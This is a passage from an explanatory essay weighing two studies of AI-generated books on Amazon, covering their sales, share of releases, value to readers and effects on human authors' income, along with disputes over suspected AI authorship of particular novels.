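Even this fall is weak evidence of harm, because most books sell best when they are new, and the books in the sample got older. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter, but many were two or three years old by 2026. If each book earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later quarter, and the number of releases never changed, there would be twelve older books for every new one by the thirteenth quarter. Average revenue per book would have fallen by 83%, from $1,000 to $169 ($2,200 / 13), without any change in the market.

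The researchers avoid this problem in a second comparison by looking only at each book's launch period. Revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books without AI text.

### Bestseller ranks and Kindle Unlimited

AI novels have also reached the higher sales ranks. Each week, the researchers listed the 25 sampled books that ranked highest on Amazon in each genre. AI novels held almost none of these places in early 2023. By spring 2026, AI novels and books with lighter AI use together held about 40%, and AI novels alone made up 31% of new entries.

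These are not Amazon's own bestseller lists, and the early ones were not very selective. If the sample grew 38.3-fold to 14,419 books, it had about 376 in the first quarter, or an average of 47 per genre. A top 25 would then have included more than half the books in an average genre, and in some weeks a genre had fewer than 25 books to rank. The share of AI novels among successful books did rise, but the lists are a poor guide to how hard it was to reach the top in 2023.

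Comparing books by launch sales is more reliable. AI novels made up 20% of the whole sample but 10% of the top-selling 5%, so some do compete near the top, though at half the rate expected from their share of the sample.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, seems to help AI novels. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many books as they like, and authors share a fund according to how many pages people read. Books without AI text led AI novels in sales share, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where most books are in the service than in genres where fewer are. One likely reason is that subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost and give up after a chapter.

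Kindle Unlimited may not be the cause, however. The comparison uses only a few genres, and those that rely on the service may differ in other ways, such as having readers who finish several books a week. The sales data also don't separate borrowed books from purchased ones.

### The wider market for e-books

The other study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), covers far more kinds of books. It includes English-language e-books in all 30 of Amazon's categories, from cookbooks to law. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated from Amazon's search results that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The increase was greatest in nonfiction. At their peaks, monthly releases were nine times as high in 2025 as in 2022 for travel books and five times as high for self-help.

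Amazon said its internal figures did not show such a large overall rise, but it would not share them, according to a press report quoted by FlowingData. The estimate is rough because Amazon's search page rounds large totals to the nearest 10,000.

Detector results support attributing the growth in book releases to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in almost none of those from before 2023. The share with AI text rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. If AI accounted for all the growth from 100,000 to 300,000 releases a month, two-thirds of new books would contain AI text, close to the share the detector found.

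The researchers measured each book's readership by counting its customer ratings, which track sales closely. They adjusted for the book's age by estimating how many ratings it would have after six years. AI books were projected to get 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They were also rated about 0.2 stars lower.

Much of this gap comes from who uses AI. Authors who had published before 2023 used it in about 10% of their later books, compared with more than 40% for newcomers, and the established authors with the most readers used it least. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. In 2023, an author's AI books received about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books. The difference then shrank, probably because the models improved. Today's models are better still, so these results may understate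 how well a new AI book can sell.

### Why one study finds 20% and the other 60%

The two AI shares describe different sets of books. The 60% figure covers books released in late 2025, while the 20% figure covers those released from January 2023 to March 2026, including the early months when few authors used AI. The 60% figure also includes nonfiction, where AI is more common than in romance or other fiction.

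The fiction study also excluded books that hardly sold, and many of those are probably AI books. If, for example, 15 of 50 AI books and 40 of 50 human books sold enough to be included, AI books would be half of all releases but only 27% of the sample (15 out of 55).

The studies also count AI use differently. Reimers and Waldfogel counted a book if its preview contained any AI text, whereas the 20% includes only novels with more than a quarter of their passages flagged. Another 17.1% of the novels had some AI text, so the share would be 37% by the looser standard. However, checking only previews lowers Reimers and Waldfogel's count, because it misses books where AI text appears only in later chapters.

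About 60% is the better estimate for all new books on Amazon in late 2025, and 20% is closer to the share among self-published novels that sold. Neither figure is therefore the true share for all books.

### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books made readers slightly better off. They measure this by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for a book and its price. Someone who would have paid $10 for a $4 novel gains $6.

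In their model, each reader picks the most appealing book or buys nothing. The average surplus is proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)],

where δ is a book's appeal, estimated from its ratings, and the sum runs over all the books on offer. The number σ shows how interchangeable books are. If σ is close to 1, one more vampire romance adds almost nothing for a reader who already has a hundred to choose from.

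The researchers calculated the surplus from all new books with and without the AI books, and found that AI books added 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other plausible values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The gain is small given that releases tripled, because most of the extra books had few readers. The increase in releases did not improve the quality of the 200 most popular new books in each category and month, so the benefit came from less popular books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) describe the gain as modest in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a later version of the paper.

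An earlier version used a different comparison. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that surplus would have fallen by 13% if average quality had declined as it did but the number of releases had stayed the same. With the extra releases, surplus rose by about 5%.

The model leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books, and it counts a sale as a benefit even if the book is wrong. This matters because health, cookery and travel are among the categories with the most AI text. The model counts a buyer who follows bad advice from an unchecked diet guide as having gained from it, at least until bad reviews put off other buyers.

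### Do AI books reduce human authors' income?

The best evidence that AI-written novels reduce sales of other novels is the fall in launch revenue for novels without AI text. The comparison excludes AI novels, so their poor sales cannot explain the fall. Revenue for novels without AI text rose in only one genre group, fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it grew by 35%. AI text had reached that group latest and least. The researchers argue that a general slump would have affected it too.

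The novelist Jess Michaels told *The New York Times* that sales had dropped steeply as ChatGPT improved, as Holloway notes in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*. One author's sales can fall for many reasons, so this account adds little to the figures.

Several facts weaken the case for this explanation. Launch revenue per book rose in 2024, including for books without AI text, although AI use was already spreading quickly. Fantasy may have sold well for other reasons, and with only eight genres, one exception can strongly affect the overall pattern. The data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether revenue per book was already falling.

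Human authors may also have been competing more with one another. Novels without detected AI text make up 62.9% of the sample, or about 700 per quarter. The first quarter had only about 376 books in total, so releases of these novels must have nearly doubled on average. Spreading the same readers over more books would lower revenue per book even if no one used AI.

The sales figures put an upper limit on the sales that other novels lost to AI novels. If everyone who bought an AI novel would otherwise have bought one of the other novels in the sample, those novels would have sold 12.1 / 87.9, or 14%, more copies at launch. By spring 2026 AI novels had about 20% of all sales, which raises the limit to 25%. The average loss is probably smaller, since some buyers would have chosen a traditionally published book or nothing at all. It could exceed the limit only if the number of AI novels also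 led readers to buy fewer books overall. Authors in the genres with the most AI novels may have lost much more than the average.

Detector error could distort the results in both directions. A novel counts as free of AI text only if Pangram flags none of its passages, and Pangram's reported false-flag rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied to each passage, about 8% of entirely human novels of 200 passages would have at least one false flag and end up in the middle group. Chance errors would almost never push a human novel past 25%, so the AI novel group is much more reliable, unless the detector consistently misreads a particular author's style.

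Missed AI text is the more serious problem, because it can make human authors appear to lose income. Suppose human novels earned $1,000 at launch in both 2023 and 2025, and undetected AI novels earned $500. If one in ten of the 2025 books classed as free of AI text were undetected AI novels, the group's average would fall by 5%. Text from newer models is sometimes harder to detect, as the tests on abstracts showed, so the error could grow over time. But only a very large number of misses would produce a big fall in measured revenue.

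Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI has driven established authors out. Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books from 2024 onwards, and in the later version of the paper, they add that these authors' output without AI stayed stable. The number of human-written books in the wider market and their average readership also stayed about the same.

This is good evidence against a collapse in human writing, but weaker evidence about income. An author whose books each earn less may write more of them to make up the difference. The readership figures for recent books are projections from a few months of ratings. They also combine self-published novelists with authors at large publishers, who may be better protected, so a loss confined to self-published romance or thrillers could easily go unnoticed in that average.

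Self-published genre novelists are probably losing some income, because AI novels now take a substantial share of sales and readers have limited time and money. The size of the loss is uncertain, and neither study tracked what individual authors earned. A better test would compare the same authors' royalties before and after 2022, both in genres with many AI books and in genres with few.

### Amazon's upload limits

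AI Business' *The AI-generated Books Trend is Getting Worse* reports that Amazon responded to the surge in AI-written books in 2023 by limiting authors to three new self-published e-books a day. Krass gives the 2026 limit as ten a week.

Even a limit of ten books a week allows one person to publish 520 a year. It would not affect novelists who write without AI, and it would not have stopped Coral Hart from publishing 200 books. About 7,000 people publishing at that rate could supply all 300,000 e-books released each month. The limit therefore restrains only the most extreme producers. A much lower limit would also affect legitimate publishers, such as someone reissuing a backlist of 30 novels, though Amazon could make exceptions for them.

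Amazon's shop may also reward frequent publishing. In Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), an extract from a *Guardian* feature, Hart says the algorithm favours authors who produce a new book at least once a month. That is one seller's impression, but if it is right, Amazon encourages the behaviour its upload limit is meant to restrain. Changing how the shop ranks new books might then curb that behaviour more than lowering the limit would.

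### *Shy Girl*

Traditional publishers release far fewer books and can refuse any of them. Their best-known case of suspected AI writing is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that Hachette withdrew in March 2026. Ballard had self-published it in February 2025, and a British edition followed in November, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. A test by Pangram's founder, Max Spero, suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated. *The New York Times* used several detectors and also pointed to gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives.

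Hachette cancelled the American edition a day after the newspaper presented its evidence, and said it would discontinue the British one too, as Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports. Ballard denied using AI and blamed an editor.

Hachette told the *Times* that it had reviewed the text thoroughly and at length, but it has never said what it found. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that there is no consensus about how the book was written. The detector score and Ballard's own account both point to AI text in the novel, but they don't show who put it there. The answer matters a great deal to Ballard's reputation but may matter less to a publisher, which could be paying for text that nobody owns, whoever added it.

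### *Daggermouth*

The fiction study named no books, but in July 2026 *The Atlantic* identified one, H.M. Wolfe's bestselling romance *Daggermouth*. Will Oremus reported that the detector had rated it as 60% AI. He conceded that there was "no definitive proof", but quoted the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer, who called it "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human-written book to get such a score.

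Wolfe denies using AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) collects angry responses from readers on TikTok. One said that the publisher was supporting Wolfe. Another pointed out that Ballard had at least admitted that an editor added AI text, whereas in Wolfe's case no one had admitted anything and the publisher had taken no action. Bransford (2026), who writes about publishing, called the article "deeply irresponsible". Tor Bramble had published the British edition in June, and the British Fantasy Society's December review, *Daggermouth by H.M. Wolfe*, lists it as an ordinary new release.

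Iyyer is probably right that chance errors could not produce a score of 60%. But running a human draft through an AI editing tool could produce the same score, so it does not show that a chatbot wrote 60% of the book. Editing with AI would still contradict a claim to have used none, but it is much less serious than having a chatbot write the book.

A method can also be accurate enough for a market study but unfair to individuals. The researchers classed 2,880 books as AI novels. If 1% of those were mistakes, the sales figures would hardly change, but 29 authors would be wrongly suspected. The researchers were right to leave the names out of their paper.

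### Contracts that depend on proof

Other publishers and agents have acted on suspected AI use without establishing what happened. In October 2026 the Canadian publisher Boréal ended its relationship with Thélyson Orélien over a prize-winning first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) reports that an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal said it could not determine exactly how AI had been used and that there might never be a definite answer. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its 2027 edition because Orélien had not disclosed AI use.

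Metadata can be stronger evidence than a detector score because it records what software did to a file. But a program may leave the same marker after checking spelling as after writing a chapter.

In July 2026, agents called off a book deal that the publisher Minotaur had won at auction. Bransford quotes their explanation that they were "no longer able to authenticate" that the book was written without AI. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the author loses the contract unless someone can show that AI was not involved. A publisher may reasonably insist on such proof before paying a large advance, but an honest author who kept no drafts would have little evidence to offer.

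In November 2026, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*, which an agent had reportedly dropped. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Mertens has drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence that she wrote it. Dated drafts in which scenes change over several months would be especially convincing.

Self-published authors rarely face these demands. An author who sells an AI novel directly on Amazon has no agent or editor, and Hart advises authors who use AI to keep quiet about it. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls on the few novels that attract a publisher or a large readership, and nearly all AI novels go on sale without anyone checking how they were written.
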